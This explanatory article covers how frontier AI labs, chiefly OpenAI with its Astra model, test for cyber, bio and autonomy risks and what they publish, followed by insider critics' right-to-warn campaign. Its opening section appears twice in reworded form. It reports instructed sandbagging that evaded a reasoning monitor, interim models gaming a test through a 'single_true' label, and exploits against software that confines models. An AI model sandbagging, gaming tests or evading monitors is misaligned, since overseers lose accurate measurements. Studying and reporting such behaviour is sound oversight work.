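# Transparency of safety testing at frontier AI labs: what internal critics ask for in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy evaluations

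## How AI labs test for dangerous capabilities and what they publish

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests on their own models. They publish some of the results in a system card (some developers call it a "model card"), a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that usually appears with the model. A separate policy, the safety framework, sets out which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

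One company therefore builds the model, writes the test, grades it and chooses how much of the results to publish. Some objections to this come from internal critics, meaning current or former employees of an AI developer who publicly criticize how it tests its models or reports on the tests. The term excludes employees who raise concerns only through the company's own channels, as well as outside researchers and bloggers. Internal critics differ from outsiders mostly in access, since they may have seen the test logs and heard colleagues argue over what the logs meant, while outsiders have the system card.

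### Three tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released on 3 September with the company's most capable public model to date, contains a plain example from each field.

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test named ExploitBench. The model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the source code and the patch for each flaw. It has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Grading software checks how far the model gets, from reaching the faulty code to running its own commands on the machine. Astra scored 100%.

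In biology, one example is TroubleshootingBench, which tests whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, introduced mistakes and described the failed outcomes. The model answers 156 questions about them, and nobody handles a pathogen during the test. OpenAI tests troubleshooting because it believes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things a would-be attacker lacks.

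An autonomy evaluation tests how far a model can carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken up hours or days of experienced researchers' time. Astra resolved 32 of them (78%).

### From threat to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs these tests. OpenAI says in it that its two main internal reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's policy, so more than one company uses this broad procedure.

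Testing starts with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it, and where an AI model would help. OpenAI's staff write it with advice from outside experts, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, approves it. It covers only harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Outsiders normally see only an outline. For Astra, OpenAI named the cyber catastrophes it had planned against, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or a major intrusion into the financial system. It showed its three detailed biological scenarios only to selected third parties, because the details might help an attacker.

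A threshold is the level of a capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers call this kind of difference uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems with no human guiding it. The definitions are public, but OpenAI writes them and can change them. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a further rewrite was under way as models approached or crossed the existing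 thresholds.

To turn a written definition of a capability into a score, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a result that it has decided beforehand to treat as a sign that the model may have the capability. Where the Safety Advisory Group asks for it, OpenAI backs this up with slower work: attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside critic, points out that the framework itself contains very little about the individual tests. Readers have to go to the system cards, which usually describe each test and give its size but often leave out the questions. OpenAI has a technical reason to withhold them, since a published question can end up in a later model's training data and measure memory from then on.

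The testers then have to bring out the most the model can do, using prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This is called elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

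In one of Astra's biology tests, the scoring of refusals determined whether the model crossed the indicative threshold of 80%. The test had 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge for making biological threats, and OpenAI recorded a score of 63.33%. But the model had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. A developer that published only the raw score would have reported a result below the threshold.

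Models could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows only that it can sandbag, not that it would do so unprompted. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

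Labs usually compare biology scores with those of human experts. On a set of virology questions, 36 specialists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.78% before any adjustment for refusals. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) had compared the company's models with the 22.1% average instead. Another biology test has an expert score of 54%, which OpenAI described in March as the experts' consensus and in September as the 80th percentile. These differences are small, and Astra exceeds both virology baselines, but a phrase like "above expert level" means little unless the reader knows which experts were tested, how many there were, and which point in their range was used.

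Staff then put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which judges, partly from the scores, whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. OpenAI publishes the ruling with a short explanation.

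If the model exceeds a threshold, the company chooses safeguards and gathers evidence that they work. The same group reviews them, and the same leadership decides. For Astra, the safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring, and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI published a summary of an internal report on these safeguards, leaving out details it thought would help attackers.

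The system card comes last. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. Companies differ in how much their cards contain. In *GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model a light read and said it lacked a good deal that he was used to finding in Anthropic's. Cards can also change after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

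A company's staff may have been using a model for some time before its card appears. Outsiders see much less of this internal deployment than of public releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model passes from research to employee use, and another before public release. The risk assessment in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with European and American legal duties in mind, covers models deployed externally but only "in some cases" those deployed internally.

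### What "6 of 10" can mean

In a hypothetical case, a developer writes in a system card that its new model solved 6 of 10 hacking tasks, and adds nothing else.

A model that scores 60% is fairly dependable at this kind of work if it had one try at each task, but may be quite undependable if it had 16 tries and a single success counted as a solve. With a chance p of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a p of only 5.6% gives 60% over 16 tries. A 5.6% chance per try could still be enough for an attacker who can try all night at little cost, but not for one whom the target locks out after the first failure.

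OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 counts success both by whether any of several attempts works and by how often a single attempt works. The model passed a simulated network attack if at least one of 16 trials succeeded. For a set of flaws in web applications, OpenAI reported the single-try success rate over three runs because it wanted to measure consistency. The card also reports that GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 long attack scenarios, with an average success rate of 11%, in tests run for OpenAI by the security company Irregular. A reader who saw only the first of these two figures would think the model much more capable than a reader who saw only the second.

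The tools a model is given matter as much. If a model solved six tasks when it could only write text, that would be more alarming than if it solved six with source code, a debugger and web access, because the text-only model has obvious room to improve once it gets those tools. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a real browser, they gave it all three, plus up to 64 subordinate agents.

The result also depends on which version of the model the developer tested. If it was the version customers get, the four failures might be refusals, and a version without safety training might solve all ten. If it was an earlier version, later training could have added skill that the figure doesn't reflect. Irregular tested a "near-final" GPT-5.4. This is common practice and probably harmless if the later changes were small, but outsiders can't check whether they were.

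How impressive a score is depends on the human baseline. Solving 6 of 10 tasks is middling if professionals solve nine in an afternoon, but extraordinary if a good team solves only one in a week.

Finally, the reader needs the score that the developer decided in advance would be alarming. The same result could reach a limit of five but not a limit of eight. A developer who picks the limit after seeing the result can always set it above the model's score, and outsiders can rule this out only if the limit was public before the test. For three new tests of biological design, OpenAI published the limits in the same card as Astra's scores. It called them preliminary, said they were difficult to set, and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. That is candid, but outsiders still can't confirm that OpenAI set the limits before it saw the scores.

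Ten tasks are also very few. For a score of 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 31% to 83% (Wilson method). The set of tasks can also change. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 web-application challenges on GPT-5.4 because of technical problems with the rest. In the card for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, as quoted by thezvi, the model solved 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's hardest set of tests. In the Astra card, the same model solved 34 of 226. In its description of Irregular's work, OpenAI doesn't explain the change, though the larger set of challenges must be part of the reason.

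### Ruling a capability out, and failing to

A developer that has not shown a model to be dangerous can make two quite different statements about it: that the model is below the threshold, or that the developer cannot rule out that the model is above it.

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests are better at showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required skill in finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It has a test for each skill. A model that fails any of them after serious efforts to elicit the skill probably lacks the full capability. OpenAI calls passing all three necessary but not sufficient. A model that passes may still lack the capability because the tests are easier than real attacks. The puzzles follow scripted paths, and the simulated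 networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder.

GPT-5.4 passed the cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". For AI self-improvement, OpenAI judged that the model's scores ruled out a High rating, which means the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer.

When labs are unsure whether a model is dangerous, they apply safeguards "as a precaution" because unneeded safeguards only annoy customers and block some legitimate work, including defensive security work, while releasing a dangerous model without them could contribute to a catastrophe. The company may also be unable to undo the help the model has given. Better evidence takes time to gather. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, with three of four tests over their indicative thresholds, and says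 that laboratory studies with human participants might still change that conclusion.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification, but OpenAI had already tightened its controls and paused Astra work that did not meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

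Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so the score was not the decisive evidence. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in by using a different flaw that it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and during that test Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. OpenAI's experts then had the model attack a real browser and a real operating system while they supervised without helping. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release.

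Irregular's findings in the same card point partly the other way. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's hardest set, but the company saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI weighed this against its own experts' result and took the more cautious reading. That seems right to me given the risk, but it was a judgement, and a company under more commercial pressure could have used the same results to argue for "cannot rule out".

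## How AI labs test for dangerous capabilities and what they publish

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer system. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run these tests on their own models. They publish part of what they find in a system card (some developers call it a "model card"), a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that is usually released with the model. In a separate policy, called a safety framework, they state which capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

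The same company therefore builds the model, writes the test, grades the results and decides how much of them to publish. Some objections to this come from internal critics, meaning current or former employees of an AI developer who publicly fault how it tests its models or reports the results. The term excludes employees who raise concerns only through the company's own channels, as well as outside researchers and bloggers. Internal critics differ from outside ones mainly in access. They may have seen the test logs and heard colleagues argue over what the logs meant, while outsiders have to rely on the system card.

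### Three tests

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, with the most capable model it had broadly released. The card contains a plain example from each of cybersecurity, biology and autonomy.

OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test named ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%. The model receives 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the source code and the patch that repaired each flaw. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Grading software checks how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to running its own commands on the machine.

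In biology, OpenAI uses TroubleshootingBench to test whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, added mistakes and described the failed results. The test has 156 questions, and no one handles a pathogen. OpenAI tests troubleshooting because it believes hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main things a would-be attacker lacks.

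An autonomy evaluation tests how far a model can carry out long tasks, including AI research, without human help. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments. Experienced researchers had taken hours or days to fix these bugs, and Astra fixed 32 of them (78%).

### From threat to system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) guides these tests. OpenAI says in it that its two main internal reports, one on capabilities and one on safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's policy, so the two companies share the same broad procedure.

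Testing starts with a threat model, a description of who might do harm, by what route, and where an AI model would help. At OpenAI, staff write it with advice from outside experts, and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, approves it. It covers only harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Outsiders normally see only an outline. For Astra, OpenAI named the cyber catastrophes it had planned against, such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software or a major intrusion into the financial system. It showed its three detailed biological scenarios only to selected third parties, because the details might help an attacker.

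A threshold is the level of a capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Researchers call this kind of difference "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-defended real systems without human guidance. These definitions are public, but OpenAI writes them and can change them. It removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a further rewrite was under way as models approached or crossed the existing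 thresholds.

OpenAI turns its written definitions of capabilities into scores by setting an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a result that it has decided beforehand to treat as a sign that the model may have the capability. When its Safety Advisory Group asks, OpenAI supplements these tests with slower work: attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations. The framework contains very little about the individual tests, as an outside critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, so readers have to go to the system cards. These usually describe each test and give its size, but often leave out the questions. One technical reason to withhold them is that published questions can end up in a later model's training data, and the test would then measure memory.

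The testers then have to try to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. This is called elicitation. OpenAI's framework calls for the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

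How a lab counts refusals can determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI tested Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge for making biological threats. The model scored 63.33%, well below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. A developer that published only the raw score would have reported the model as below the threshold.

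Models could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI still concluded that it probably could not catch sandbagging reliably.

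Labs usually judge a model's score on a biology test by comparing it with the scores of human experts. On one set of virology questions, 36 specialists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.78% before any adjustment for refusals. Six months earlier, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had compared its models with the 22.1% average instead. Another biology test has an expert score of 54%, which OpenAI described in March as the experts' consensus and in September as the 80th percentile. These differences are minor, and Astra exceeds both virology baselines, but a phrase like "above expert level" means little unless the reader knows which experts were tested, how many there were, and which point in their range was used.

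Staff then put the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The scores alone do not determine this judgement. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The public gets the ruling and a short explanation.

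If the model is over a threshold, the company chooses safeguards and gathers evidence that they work. The same group reviews them, and the same leadership decides. For Astra, the safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, automatic monitoring, and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI published only a summary of an internal report on these safeguards, omitting details it thought would help attackers.

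The last step is the system card, in which OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. It reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. Some companies' cards contain more than others. In *GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi called OpenAI's card for that model a light read that lacked a good deal of what he was used to finding in Anthropic's. Cards can also change after publication. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's health scores on 22 September after finding that it had set up the test wrongly.

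A company's staff may have been using a model for some time before its card appears. Outsiders see much less of this internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote with European and American legal duties in mind, the risk assessment covers models in external use but only "in some cases" those in internal use.

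### What "6 of 10" can mean

In a hypothetical example, a developer writes in a system card that its new model solved 6 of 10 hacking tasks, and adds nothing else.

A model that solves 60% of tasks is fairly dependable at this kind of work if it had one try at each, but may be quite undependable if it had 16 tries and needed only one success. With a chance p of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that succeeds on 5.6% of tries would solve a task within 16 tries about 60% of the time. That success rate per try could still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying all night at little cost, but not for one who is locked out after the first failure.

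OpenAI counted successes in two ways in its system card for GPT-5.4. It passed the model on a simulated network attack if at least one of 16 trials succeeded. For a set of flaws in web applications, it reported the single-try success rate over three runs to measure consistency. The card also includes results from Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, GPT-5.4 solved 5 of 11 challenges, with an average success rate of 11%. Both figures are correct, but each alone would give a reader quite a different impression of the model.

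The tools a model is given matter just as much when interpreting its results. Solving six problems would be more alarming from a model that could only write text than from one with source code, a debugger and web access, because the text-only model has obvious room to improve once it is given those tools. When OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a real browser, they gave it all of these tools and up to 64 subordinate agents.

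The result also depends on which version of the model the developer tested. If it was the version customers get, the four failures might be refusals, and a version without safety training might solve all ten. If it was an earlier version, later training could have added skill that the figure doesn't reflect. Irregular tested a "near-final" GPT-5.4, which is probably harmless if the later changes were small, but an outsider has to trust that they were.

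The human baseline can completely change what a score of 6 out of 10 means. The score is middling if professionals solve nine of the tasks in an afternoon, but extraordinary if a good team solves only one in a week.

Finally, the reader needs to know what score the developer decided in advance would be alarming. The same result could reach a limit of five but fall short of a limit of eight. A developer who picks the limit after seeing the result can always choose one the model hasn't reached, and outsiders can rule this out only if the limit was public before the test. For three new tests of biological design, OpenAI published the limits in the same card as Astra's scores. It was candid that the limits were preliminary and difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. But outsiders still can't confirm that OpenAI set the limits before it saw the scores.

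Ten tasks is also a very small sample. For a score of 6 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) for the true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. The set of tasks can also change. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 web-application challenges on GPT-5.4 because of technical problems with the rest. On Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved 19 of 197 challenges according to its own card, as quoted by thezvi, but 34 of 226 according to the Astra card. The set of challenges had evidently grown, but OpenAI gives no reason for the change in its account of Irregular's work.

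### Ruling a capability out, and failing to

When a developer has not shown a model to be dangerous, it can say that the model is below the threshold, or it can make the quite different statement that it cannot rule out that the model is above it.

The tests provide better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required skill in finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and operating consistently. It has a test for each skill and describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for the full capability. A model that fails one test after serious elicitation probably lacks that capability, but one that passes them all may lack it too, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The puzzles follow scripted paths, and the simulated networks have no defenders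 who might notice an intruder.

GPT-5.4 passed the cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI treated it as High in that area "even though we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities". OpenAI reached a firmer conclusion on AI self-improvement, where High means the equivalent of a capable mid-career research engineer. It judged that the model's scores ruled out that level of capability.

Labs apply safeguards "as a precaution" when they are unsure whether a model is dangerous because leaving safeguards off a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe, a far worse outcome than annoying customers and blocking some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Better evidence also takes time to gather. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology on a precautionary basis, with three of four tests over their indicative thresholds, and acknowledges that further laboratory studies of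 uplift might change the conclusion.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that this was a preliminary assessment, not yet a classification. OpenAI had nevertheless already tightened its controls and paused Astra work that did not meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model did meet the threshold. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development, and it judged the new safeguards adequate itself, just as it had assessed the model.

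The perfect ExploitBench score was weak evidence for the ruling because OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the flaws. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in using a different one from 2024 that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 newer flaws, during which Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown ones. Next, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system while they supervised without helping. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. Twelve hours later, it had adapted the attack to the official release.

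Some of Irregular's findings in the same card point the other way. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI weighed this against its own experts' result and took the more cautious reading. That was a judgement, and a company keener to avoid the label could have used the same results to argue for staying at "cannot rule out".

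### Three demands

Calls for transparency about safety testing usually combine three separate requests, that a developer publish its method, publish its results, and let someone else check both. A company can meet one of these without meeting the others. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets in an internal test of software similar to what confines its own models. It withheld the names of the software because nearly all the flaws were still unknown to the public, so readers have the result but cannot repeat the test. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, describes procedure at length but contains no results.

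Readers may be unable to tell that a test is faulty even from a full description and a full set of scores. In one biology test, which OpenAI has now retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were right. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one was right because a label in the test software contained "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts, and someone who had only the card could not have found it.

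Irregular, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute each ran their own tests of Astra, and OpenAI included the results in its card. These outside tests provide a valuable second measurement, but they don't check OpenAI's own tests. They also depend on the developer, since OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation if the company deems it warranted and when it is available and feasible. The UK institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but it had too little time for in-depth testing and could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent. Checking the developer's own work requires access to logs, prompts and model versions. This is roughly the job of embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work with a developer's internal systems over a period.

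The usual reasons for secrecy justify withholding some of this material. A working exploit or a detailed attack scenario could help a criminal, and a test soon stops measuring anything once its questions are public. Neither reason justifies withholding the number of attempts, the version of the model, the tools it had, the size of the expert group or the score that would have counted as alarming. Proposed reporting standards for biology tests would have developers report similar facts. When a developer must withhold details, the public has only the developer's word for them unless someone independent has examined them.

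## The 2024 open letter and William Saunders's Senate testimony

In May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork raised a public question about whether departing staff could tell outsiders what they knew about the company's safety testing.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize it. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, later wrote that such clauses bound former staff for life. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting equity worth about $1.7 million at risk, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted. The agreement also forbade people to mention that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders learned of it only after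 he had refused and the news site Vox had investigated.

OpenAI reversed course within a week of Vox's report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former staff it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released most former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had not known about the equity terms, but Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* described leaked documents that he and other senior executives had signed.

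### Thirteen signatures and four principles

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the companies building the most advanced models. Four were current OpenAI employees, who all signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation. Seven were former OpenAI employees, of whom Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed by name. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

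The signatories asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
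4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

These would protect the people who could say when a company's account of its testing was wrong, but none would require a company to publish a test result or admit an outside tester. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Hilton praised OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then in an earlier version, as thorough. But he said the public had no good way to tell whether the company was following it, and a team that got too little time for its tests could complain only to the company itself.

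### The argument from private knowledge

The letter argues that AI companies know much that the public doesn't about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have financial incentives not to volunteer it. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking out. The signatories conclude that the companies should promise to let them do so.

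Few people would dispute the first premise. Saunders later gave a good example in his Senate testimony, saying that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The company's public statements about security did not reveal this.

Some of what insiders report is secondhand. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did this without approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft's spokesman denied in the same article that the tests had used any OpenAI model. An account like this is a good reason to investigate, but it isn't enough to establish what happened.

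Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identifies only one specific complaint in the Times article, the Bing story. It says the letter contains surprisingly little about what safe development would involve, but allows that the signatories' agreements with their employers might explain the lack of detail. That explanation is plausible but hard to check, because readers can't tell whether signatories are barred from giving details or have none to give.

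The claim about weak obligations was accurate for the United States in 2024. OpenAI had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023, but they were voluntary. In July 2024, Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter in which five senators asked the company to document how it would meet those commitments and whether independent experts could test its models before release. OpenAI replied that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts on the risks of GPT-4o, then its newest model. This was informative, but the company disclosed it because senators asked, and the number of experts doesn't show what they tested or found. The claim is weaker now because California passed a disclosure law in 2025.

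The letter describes employees as "among the few" who can hold the companies to account, which doesn't rule out boards and outside testers. The signatories didn't think special corporate structures were enough, and recent events at OpenAI supported their view. Its board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour, but he returned within days and most of the board left. Outside testing was at an early stage. In August 2024, according to Altman, OpenAI was still working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access.

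The signatories were a small share of OpenAI's current and former staff, and the letter doesn't show how many of their colleagues agreed with them. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers. He signed because he thought every lab should protect employees who did have concerns to raise, so his signature supports that principle but isn't evidence of any particular failure of testing.

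The last premise, that agreements stop employees from speaking, covers both confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who works at METR, which evaluates AI models, explained the difference in a comment that thezvi reprinted. A confidentiality agreement already forbids criticism based on anything a person saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement clause only adds a ban on criticism based on public information. Barnes considered confidentiality one of the biggest obstacles to safety criticism. She also pointed to informal pressure, such as a lab becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's colleagues.

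OpenAI's concession in May therefore left the more important restriction, confidentiality, in place. A former employee could now call the company reckless, but could not necessarily reveal that it had skipped a test. Even Kokotajlo, who had refused the exit agreement, was still bound by confidentiality terms from when he joined.

OpenAI also released former employees inconsistently. Some received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others got a clear release from the clause. One of them, Jeremy Schlatter, asked for permission before mentioning his release, since the original agreement forbade him to acknowledge its existence. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites an estimate that over 500 people may have signed such agreements, and counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release. (AIWI supports whistleblowers at AI companies,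 and Kokotajlo belongs to one of its campaigns.) The count is probably low more because people kept quiet than because OpenAI was reluctant to release them. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, was confident that the company had widely retracted the agreements.

Ordinary whistleblower law offered limited help because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct. If no law requires a test, an employee who reports that the company skipped it may have no protection. Lawrence Lessig, the law professor who represented the group without charge, argued that AI workers needed to be able to discuss risks as well as crimes. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial regulator, that the agreements were themselves illegal. Senator Grassley, a Republican, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping staff from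 making protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley, 2024).

### The objection about leaks

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers needed some protection but called the letter a serious error. He argued that confidential information from a frontier lab can be dangerous in itself, and that the fourth principle would in effect let safety staff disclose it whenever they judged it right. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. He would have accepted a narrower request, limited to discussing risks without disclosing confidential material.

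The letter's signatories accept that staff should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They say employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, and should be free to go public only if there is no such process or it has failed. According to thezvi, Saunders and Ziegler explained that the aim was to get companies to create a process that people would use. A company that disliked public disclosures could make them less likely by creating such a process.

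Amanda Askell of Anthropic responded to the point about meetings by saying that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay the launch but included her because they trusted her to be reasonable.

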